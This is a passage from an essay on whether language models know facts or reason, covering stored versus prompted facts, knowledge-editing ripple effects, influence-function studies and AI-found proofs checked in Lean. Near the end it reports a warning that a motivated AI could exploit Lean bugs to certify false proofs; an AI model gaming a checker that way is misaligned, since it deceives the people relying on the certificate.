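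One reason networks draw conclusions better from facts in a prompt than from stored facts is that attention layers can use the prompt directly, whereas a network has to retrieve stored facts from its weights in the right order and form. The model can also take the question into account as it processes a prompt. In training, it stores a fact before anyone has asked about it, and its weights change only in ways that help predict the text. Lampinen and colleagues narrowed the gap by having a model write out conclusions from the training text and adding them to the training data. As with the reversal remedies, the model may then have stored the conclusions instead of learning to draw them.

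Small models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) describes a test of models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The models then had to say when one of those others was born. The best models were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing, and lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of other text came first.

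### A city known only by its distances

Networks can also draw conclusions that their training text doesn't state. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained models further on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. No single distance was enough to identify the city as Paris, but the distances together were. The models could then name the city and answer other questions about it, with no distances in the prompt and no written-out reasoning. In other experiments, models trained further on only the results of separate coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. These abilities were unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden pattern was complicated.

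A person who learned that an unnamed city was about 250 km from Sydney and 470 km from Melbourne could likewise use a map and a pair of compasses to work out that it was Canberra. She would have inferred this, and it seems fair to say that the network infers something too.

A network can identify a city from scattered distances but can't reverse a sentence, probably because of what training rewards. Treating the unnamed city as Paris makes all the distances easier to predict, so training favours weights that do this. Reversing the sentence about Daphne Barrington wouldn't make any of the training sentences easier to predict. If this explanation is right, a network draws the conclusions that help it predict its training text, and may not draw many others.

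### What else changes when one fact changes

If Lionel Messi moves to a different football team, he probably also plays in a different league and lives in a different country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether such consequences follow when researchers edit a fact in a network's weights. They prepared 5,000 edits, each with questions about related facts. After an edit that gave the musician Prince a new brother, for example, a model should

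- name Prince as a sibling of the new brother
- give the brother's profession when asked what Prince's siblings do
- include him among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince
- give the same answers about "Prince Roger Nelson", Prince's full name
- still name Prince's sister Tyka
- still name the same mother.

Three popular editing methods usually changed the fact but did poorly on most of these tests. Larger models handled the consequences better, while edits about famous subjects led to more logical mistakes. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than the editing methods, but was still far from perfect. Work on the problem continued in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

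The failures are better evidence about editing than about facts that a network learns in the ordinary way. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on many invented documents that made a false claim about baking, it did apply the claim to new tasks. But with so many documents, some may also have stated consequences of the claim, which would have left the model less to infer.

People don't update all their beliefs at once either. Someone who hears on the radio that Australia has moved its capital to Dalgety may still tell a visitor the next day that the embassies are moving to a new street in Canberra, but we would expect her to correct herself once she thought about it.

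### Which fact should go?

When an observation conflicts with what people believe, they have to decide which belief to give up. The philosopher W. V. Quine compared our beliefs to a web, with logic and basic science near the centre and everyday observations at the edge. We are reluctant to give up the central beliefs because so many others depend on them. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws, looked for another planet and found Neptune.

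Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, tested whether models keep accepting central facts when given apparent counterexamples. They wrote 1,709 items, each pairing a general fact, such as that young amphibians live in water, with an observation that seemed to contradict it. In one task, the model chose between two explanations of the observation, one that denied the fact and one that mentioned special circumstances, such as food or shelter on land. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose the explanation consistent with the fact about 80 per cent of the time.

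In another task, models had to choose which of two statements to revise, and most did much worse. The largest Flan-T5 model protected the general fact in 83.1 per cent of cases in the first task but only 7.1 per cent in this one. When told that someone had observed a kidney outside the abdomen, GPT-4 chose to revise the statement that kidneys are in the abdomen rather than the statement that the observation was not mistaken. Kim and Thorne conclude that models only partly fit Quine's account.

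The second task may have been confusing, because the model could protect the fact only by revising a statement that there was no mistake or no special circumstance. The smallest Flan-T5 model protected the fact 81.3 per cent of the time, and it probably didn't have a better grasp of science than the largest. Many of the general facts also have exceptions, as the platypus is to the claim that mammals don't lay eggs. Kim and Thorne didn't give the tasks to people, who might have found the second one confusing too.

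Evidence from other experiments is mixed. The false claims that Slocum and colleagues found hardest to implant mostly contradicted basic science, as Quine would lead us to expect. But Sokol and colleagues persuaded a model to accept that the Earth is flat. A test using Canberra would give a model one blog post calling Sydney the capital and check whether the model treats the post as doubtful or changes its answers about Australia.

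### East–west, north–south and parallel

People can hold beliefs for years without putting them together. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis admitted that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis thought that his beliefs had been divided into separate fragments, which guided him on different occasions. He clearly still knew something about the streets of Princeton, despite the inconsistency.

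Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak found a similar division in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980). They asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. One answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some people had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. Many didn't think of using the story until the experimenters hinted that it might help, and then most found the answer.

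So a network's failure to combine two facts doesn't by itself show that it knows neither. But a network that has to answer in one pass may fail even when the question brings the two facts together. Lewis, by contrast, could see the conflict as soon as he considered the three beliefs together, and Gick and Holyoak's readers needed only a hint.

### Did it know all along?

Suppose a model can't immediately say where Russ's spouse was born, but answers correctly after writing that Russ is married to Hay. Neither the marriage nor Hay's birthplace was in the prompt, so this is good evidence that the model's weights already stored both facts, and that the model knew them if it can know anything. Because the model might have guessed that Russ is married to Hay, one can also ask about each fact separately in a new conversation.

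The closure principle implies that the model comes to know where Russ's spouse was born when it competently deduces it, not that it already knew. In a similar case in Plato's *Meno*, a boy who has never studied geometry answers a series of questions and works out how to draw a square with twice the area of another. Socrates says that the answer was in him from the start, but most people today would say that the boy knew some simpler things and came to know the answer by reasoning from them.

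If knowing a fact requires being able to draw conclusions from it, there is still no good reason to require a network to draw them in a single pass. A woman who is asked when the director of *Jaws* was born will probably think "Spielberg" before she thinks of a year. If she had to answer before the name came to mind, she would fail too, but we wouldn't say she didn't know who directed the film. Writing down the steps doesn't rule out knowledge either, since people who do long multiplication on paper still know their times tables.

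Writing helps less when nothing in the question leads to the stored fact. A model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son might go through famous actors and recall each one's mother until it reached Tom Cruise, which would show that it had known who his mother was all along. But a model will do this only if it is looking for the answer. When a user asks for a hotel near the Australian parliament, nobody has told the model to work out which city that is. If it books a room in Sydney and corrects the booking only after the user asks where parliament sits, it is like the readers who needed a hint about the general, because it knew the capital but didn't use that knowledge when it booked the room.

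## How does the question of knowledge differ from the question of reasoning?

Knowledge and reasoning are different, so testing a model for each takes different evidence. A model that books a Sydney hotel for a visitor to the Australian parliament may know that parliament sits in Canberra. If so, its mistake is a failure to reason, and quizzing it on capitals would not reveal the problem.

### A state and a process

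Knowing is a state, while reasoning is a process. In *Verbs and Times* (1957), the philosopher Zeno Vendler observed that "I am running" can answer "What are you doing?", but "I am knowing" can't. A woman knows the capital of Australia even while she is asleep, and she can't be halfway through knowing it. Her reasoning starts when she wonders where to watch a debate, and a phone call can interrupt it. Similarly, a fact can stay in a network's weights while nobody is using the network, but the network can reason only while it is running.

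Knowledge also requires truth, while good reasoning can start from false premises. A man who believes that Australia's parliament sits in the capital, and that the capital is Sydney, reasons well when he concludes that parliament sits in Sydney. Mathematicians often assume something they think is false to show that it leads to a contradiction. So a model that gives a wrong answer didn't know the right one, but it may have reasoned well from a false premise. One can check by putting the true premise in the prompt and asking again.

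People can know one fact without knowing similar ones. The woman may know the capital of Australia but not Palau's. The ability to reason is more general. If she can work out where Australia's parliament sits from two premises, we expect her to do the same for any country, even an invented one. This generality has limits in people too. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students which of four cards they had to turn over to check a rule. Nearly three-quarters chose correctly when the rule was about who may drink beer, but hardly any did with a rule of the same form about letters and numbers.

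The two questions therefore need opposite tests. We can test whether someone knows a fact by asking about it in different ways, and whether she can make a certain kind of inference by asking the same form of question about different facts.

### What a memorised answer shows

Suppose a model taking a maths test has to give the time a bus reaches Sydney if it leaves Canberra at 9.40 am and the trip takes 3 hours and 35 minutes. The model answers 1.15 pm. Someone then finds the question and its answer on a web page in the training data. The model's answer is no longer good evidence that it can add times, because it may have recalled the answer. But it may still know the answer. A pupil who saw the answer sheet before an exam hasn't worked anything out, yet if the sheet was reliable, she knows when the bus arrives. She loses her mark because the exam was a test of arithmetic.

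If the leaked question had been "What is the capital of Australia?", the leak would hardly matter. Nobody can calculate a country's capital, so people and networks both have to learn it somewhere and remember it. A memorised answer can still fall short of knowledge for other reasons. The model may produce it only after one exact string of words, like a child who can recite a sentence about Canberra but can't answer questions about it.

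Rewording the question helps settle that doubt. Suppose the new version has a coach leaving Canberra at twenty to ten and taking 215 minutes to reach Sydney. If the model still answers 1.15 pm, it has linked the time to more than one string of words, so it is more plausible that it knows when the bus arrives. This is much weaker evidence that it can add times, because the right answer hasn't changed and the model may have recognised the old question. The training data may also contain reworded copies of a test question. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite evidence that such copies can get past filters that look for matching words and still affect scores.

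To test whether a model can do arithmetic or has only memorised the answer, a tester has to change the numbers. Suppose a model correctly says that a bus leaving at 9.40 am on a journey of 3 hours 35 minutes arrives at 1.15 pm. If the departure time is changed to 10.05, a model that answers 1.40 pm has probably done the sum, while one that still answers 1.15 pm has probably recalled the old answer. The second model may still know when the 9.40 bus arrives. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new questions to match a popular test of school arithmetic. Some models did noticeably worse on the new questions, which suggests that they had memorised some of the old ones, but the leading models did about as well on both.

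### A look-up table, a logic program and a thermostat

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had listed a sensible reply to everything a person could type in an hour's conversation. The machine finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the next line. It could pass for an intelligent person, but it doesn't work anything out. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) point out that Block's example fits the current worry that models merely retrieve what they say. A simpler look-up table, containing only capital cities, appears below.

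| | Passes from premises to conclusions | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the right capital for Australia** | a person who remembers that the capital is Canberra and works out where to watch a debate | a look-up table with the entry "Australia: Canberra" |
| **Doesn't** | a logic program that starts from "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and derives that parliament sits in Sydney | a thermostat |

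The top row reads "has the right capital" instead of "knows" because, on most accounts, the look-up table doesn't know anything. It has no beliefs, and it can do only one thing with its entry. Some interpretationists might have to credit Block's original machine with beliefs, since it would talk just like someone who had them. Block meant the example as an objection to judging minds by behaviour alone. A better example of knowing without reasoning is a person who remembers the capital when asked, although she can reason on other occasions.

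The logic program's only fault is its false premise. If its programmer changes "Sydney" to "Canberra", it will reach the right conclusion about parliament with the same rules. One might object that the program doesn't really reason, because reasoning starts from something one holds to be true and the program doesn't hold anything to be true. It still shows that good rules of inference don't protect against false premises.

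A language model may recall one country's capital, work out where a second country's parliament sits, and reason correctly from a mistake about a third. Because its knowledge and reasoning can vary from question to question, a single verdict on whether "it knows" or "it reasons" is seldom informative.

### People who lose one and keep the other

Semantic dementia is a brain disease in which people gradually lose their knowledge of facts and word meanings. A patient may no longer know what a capital is, let alone which city is Australia's. Other abilities often survive much longer. In 2001, Marinella Cappelletti and colleagues described a patient who had lost much of his knowledge of words and objects but could still do arithmetic well.

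Damage to the front of the brain can have the opposite effect. In *A System for Relational Reasoning in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (1999), James Waltz and colleagues compared patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, with patients who had damage to the front of the temporal lobes. They asked both groups to put people in order of height, using statements such as "Beth is taller than Tina". The prefrontal patients could do this when the statements came in a helpful order, but did very badly when they had to combine statements that were out of order. The temporal patients had no special trouble with out-of-order statements, but did worse than the prefrontal patients on tests of factual knowledge and memory.

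The groups were small, and neither had completely lost one ability while fully keeping the other. But few people would say that a woman has stopped knowing the capital of Australia because she can no longer put three people in order of height. This counts against the view that knowing something requires being good at reasoning in general. It doesn't refute the view that a belief must lead to some conclusions, because the prefrontal patients could still draw easy ones. Nor do these results show that knowledge and reasoning can separate in a network, since networks have no prefrontal cortex.

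### Documents with answers and documents with methods

Some of the best evidence that knowledge and reasoning are separate comes from Ruis and colleagues, who studied which training documents two models relied on to recall facts and which they relied on to do mathematics. The models, made by the company Cohere, had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the world's tallest mountain is, and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7, for which it wrote out its steps.

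The obvious way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and see how the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the result with this formula:

influence of document *x* = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*).

Here ∇*L*(*x*) describes how training on the document pushes each weight, and *H*⁻¹ corrects for how firmly the rest of the training text holds the weights in place. The function *f* measures how probable the model makes its answer, so ∇*f* describes how much the answer depends on each weight. A document has a large influence if it pushes the weights that the answer depends on. Ruis and colleagues calculated this influence for every question and 5 million documents sampled from the training text.

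They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer to each question.

| Answer found among the 500 most influential documents | Factual questions | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35-billion-parameter model | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found answers to some of the steps in lower-ranked documents in the sample. The highly ranked documents often showed a method instead. For the 20 questions about the slope of a line, text or code that calculated slopes appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one.

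Documents that influenced the models' answers to one slope question also tended to influence their answers to slope questions with different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such overlap, nor did questions that looked mathematical but needed no reasoning. The models also relied less on each document for mathematics than for facts. One would expect these results if the models had learned methods from many examples and facts from the particular texts that stated them.

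Finding an answer in the influential documents can therefore support the claim that a model knows something but undermine the claim that it reasoned. If the documents state the answer to a factual question, the model probably learned the fact from a text that gave it, much as a reader learns "Canberra" from an atlas, but if they state the answer to a sum, the model may only have copied it. The percentages for factual questions don't show how often a correct answer came from a text that stated it, because Ruis and colleagues chose equal numbers of questions that the models got right and wrong.

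Ruis and colleagues considered whether the models had instead copied the mathematical answers from rare documents outside the sample. They think this is unlikely, because the sums were so simple and the documents they found were so relevant. They don't rule out that models sometimes retrieve a solution, since a model can memorise a test question that appears often enough. Their models are now old, and they didn't study the later training that turned them into assistants.

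### Good at mathematics and bad at facts

One model can also outscore another on a reasoning test but do much worse on a test of factual knowledge. In December 2024, Microsoft released Phi-4, a small model it had trained largely on artificial text meant to teach reasoning. Phi-4 scored about 80 per cent on competition mathematics problems, while GPT-4o, presumably a much larger model, scored about 75 per cent. But Phi-4 correctly answered only 3 per cent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, compared with 39 per cent for GPT-4o. Microsoft had trained Phi-4 to decline questions it would probably get wrong, but losing a few lucky guesses can hardly explain so large a gap.

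A small network has little room for thousands of unrelated facts, but a single method can solve any number of equations. Similarly, a gifted mathematics student may not know the capitals of many countries, and that is no reason to doubt her proofs.

Reinforcement learning can widen the gap between reasoning and knowledge, because developers often use it on mathematics and programming, where it adds few facts about the world. A small experiment in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this. Ma and Hewitt added "think step-by-step" to questions for four models that already wrote out their reasoning. All four scored higher on two sets of factual questions, with GPT-OSS-20B improving by just over 1 per cent, but the added instruction didn't help on mathematics problems. Ma and Hewitt suggest that reinforcement learning had already taught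 the models to reason well about mathematics, but not about how to recall facts.

It is less clear how much new ability this training creates. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies that compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The trained models usually did better when given only a few attempts at a problem, but not when given a great many. This suggests that training mostly made the models more likely to give answers they could already reach. That is probably no longer the full explanation in 2026, when models prove conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for years.

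### Writing as a way of remembering

Calderon and colleagues found that written-out reasoning can help a model recall a stored fact even when there is nothing to work out. Gekhman and colleagues investigated why, using three models that can answer with or without reasoning. They gave each model up to 100 attempts per question and counted a question as answered if any attempt was right. Reasoning helped all three models, and in some cases it nearly doubled the share of questions they answered. It helped no more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, so breaking a question into parts was probably not the main reason for the improvement.

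To find out why, they replaced the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length.

| Right on a single attempt | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| no reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| the model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Meaningless filler text produced most of the gain on a single attempt. Every extra token gives the network more computation before it has to answer, and it can apparently use this to retrieve a fact. But when the model had many attempts, it found right answers with its own reasoning that it didn't find with filler, so the content mattered too. Beyond a certain length, adding more filler made the results worse.

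The useful content in the reasoning was mostly related facts. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but when it reasoned first, it listed the kings and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the statement that he was the tenth and gave the model the remaining facts with its reasoning turned off. It still answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

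Much of this is remembering rather than reasoning. The names of other kings are poor evidence that Birendra was the tenth, but they help the model recall his name, just as thinking back to a geography lesson helped the woman with "Canberra" on the tip of her tongue. "Written-out reasoning" is therefore a misleading name for some of what models write.

In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning helped most where recall was hardest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points when the facts came from the least visited pages and by 11.3 points when they came from the most visited. The models that developers had trained to reason also became more consistent, giving a higher share of right answers when asked the same question repeatedly. If reasoning had only made them guess more widely, their answers should have become less consistent.

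In a few cases, the model answered correctly when it reasoned, even though it had failed the test of whether it had stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues call this "inference without encoding". The model may have worked out the answer from other facts, guessed well, or stored the fact in a way that the test missed. It came to know something new only if it worked out the answer, and we can't tell whether it did from the length of what it wrote.

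### Reasoning from what one remembers

Reasoning in turn depends on memory, because a model has to recall any premises it isn't given. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with a search engine to check the factual claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 per cent of its answers were right when all of these claims were correct, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. Hard questions could cause both false claims and wrong answers, so they also compared different attempts at the same question. False claims still went with fewer right answers, though the difference appears to have been smaller.

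A wrong conclusion can come from a gap in knowledge or from a failure to use what is known. Suppose a model's answer places the Australian parliament within walking distance of the Sydney Opera House. We can ask it separately which city is the capital. If the answer is "Sydney", the mistake probably came from a false premise. If the answer is "Canberra", the model had the fact but didn't use it. We can then put the fact in the prompt and ask about the parliament again. The same two questions would work for a tourist who made this mistake.

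Answering two-step questions about stored facts requires both knowledge and reasoning, so a low score doesn't show which one failed unless researchers also test each fact alone.

### Who knows that a new theorem is true?

When a model works out that the 10.05 bus reaches Sydney at 1.40 pm, it may never have seen that answer before. In November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced that its research system had solved a much harder problem by proving the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009.

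The conjecture is about polynomials in *n* variables, each of which is 0 or 1. A variable's influence measures how much the polynomial's value tends to change when that variable flips. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial of degree *d* always has a value between 0 and 1, and that value varies by more than some fixed amount, then at least one variable has an influence of 1/poly(*d*) or more, where poly(*d*) is a fixed polynomial in *d*. The new proof shows that this influence is at least roughly 1/*d*⁶, however many variables there are.

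Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains how this result limits quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm reads its input *T* times, a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* gives the probability that it answers "yes". An ordinary computer can read the most influential variable, put its value into the polynomial, and repeat this until the polynomial is almost constant. The polynomial then shows how the quantum algorithm would probably answer. The number of reads this takes grows only polynomially in *T*. So for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs.

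The system ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. It had a complete proof on the third day and later improved the result twice, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026). Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that a key step was a new inequality that built on earlier work by the mathematicians Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. The system therefore didn't find the theorem in its training text, so its success can't be explained by the kind of leak that makes a maths test unreliable, in which test material appears in the training data.

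If the system has beliefs at all, there is a good case that it knew the theorem. In one respect the case is stronger than the case that a network knows Canberra is the capital of Australia. The network usually can't identify the page it learned this from, but the reasons for the theorem are all in the proof, where an internalist can inspect them. The proof need not record how the system found the result. Mathematicians often guess a theorem first and look for the proof later, and they know the theorem once they have the proof.

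The system's knowledge would also be less lasting than a person's, because finding the proof didn't change the model's weights. Without the proof or a search engine, a new copy of the model would be no better informed about the conjecture than before. Similarly, a mathematician might prove a theorem, write it in a notebook and forget it overnight. She would have known the theorem when she proved it, but would have to learn it again from her notebook. The fact about Canberra, by contrast, stays in the weights after every conversation ends.

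Lean, the program that checked the proof, is a weaker candidate. It confirmed each step of the formal proof, and a second, independent version of Lean repeated the check. But Lean, like the logic program that started from "Sydney", applies its rules to whatever it receives, and it would accept a false conclusion if someone added a false assumption. It also can't check whether the formal statement matches the conjecture Aaronson and Ambainis had in mind. Infobae reports that a human reader has to confirm this. Lean is more like a reliable clock, from which people can learn the time even though the clock doesn't know it.

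Different readers know the theorem in different ways. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan wrote an explanation of the proof, so they can give the reasons themselves. Aaronson wrote in November that he hadn't yet understood the proof but believed it was correct, because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it. If a woman can know the capital of Australia from an atlas, that is enough for knowledge. Years earlier, he had correctly predicted that the conjecture was true, but most mathematicians would say that nobody knew it until there was a proof.

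Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that the mathematician Peter Scholze wasn't entirely sure of one of his own proofs before Lean checked it. If someone can know a thing without being confident of it, Scholze may have already known that his theorem was true, and the check gave him another reason to believe it.

A reliabilist will ask how often certified proofs turn out to be wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one have failed. He also warns that bugs in Lean once allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could probably exploit such bugs. So a certificate is excellent evidence that a proof is correct, but its reliability could depend on what the system that produced the proof was trying to do.

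### Knowing that it is true and understanding why

Mathematicians now often have a proof before anyone understands it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, and the next day Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes mathematicians using Lean to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation that others can follow. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, obtained with Anthropic models in November, has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, which may take years.

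Understanding raises a third question, besides those of knowledge and reasoning. Philosophers often describe it as seeing how things are connected, and unlike knowledge of a single fact, it comes in degrees. Chen and colleagues compare two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past measurements and is right 83 per cent of the time. The other uses the equation *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance, and is right 76 per cent of the time. The second arguably understands falling better despite its lower score, because its equation states how distance depends on time. One proposed test of understanding is whether someone can say what would have happened if things had been different. A woman may know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and work out that parliament sits there, without understanding why Australia didn't choose one of its two largest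 cities. If she learns that Sydney and Melbourne were rivals and Canberra was the compromise, she can say what might have happened if there had been only one large city.
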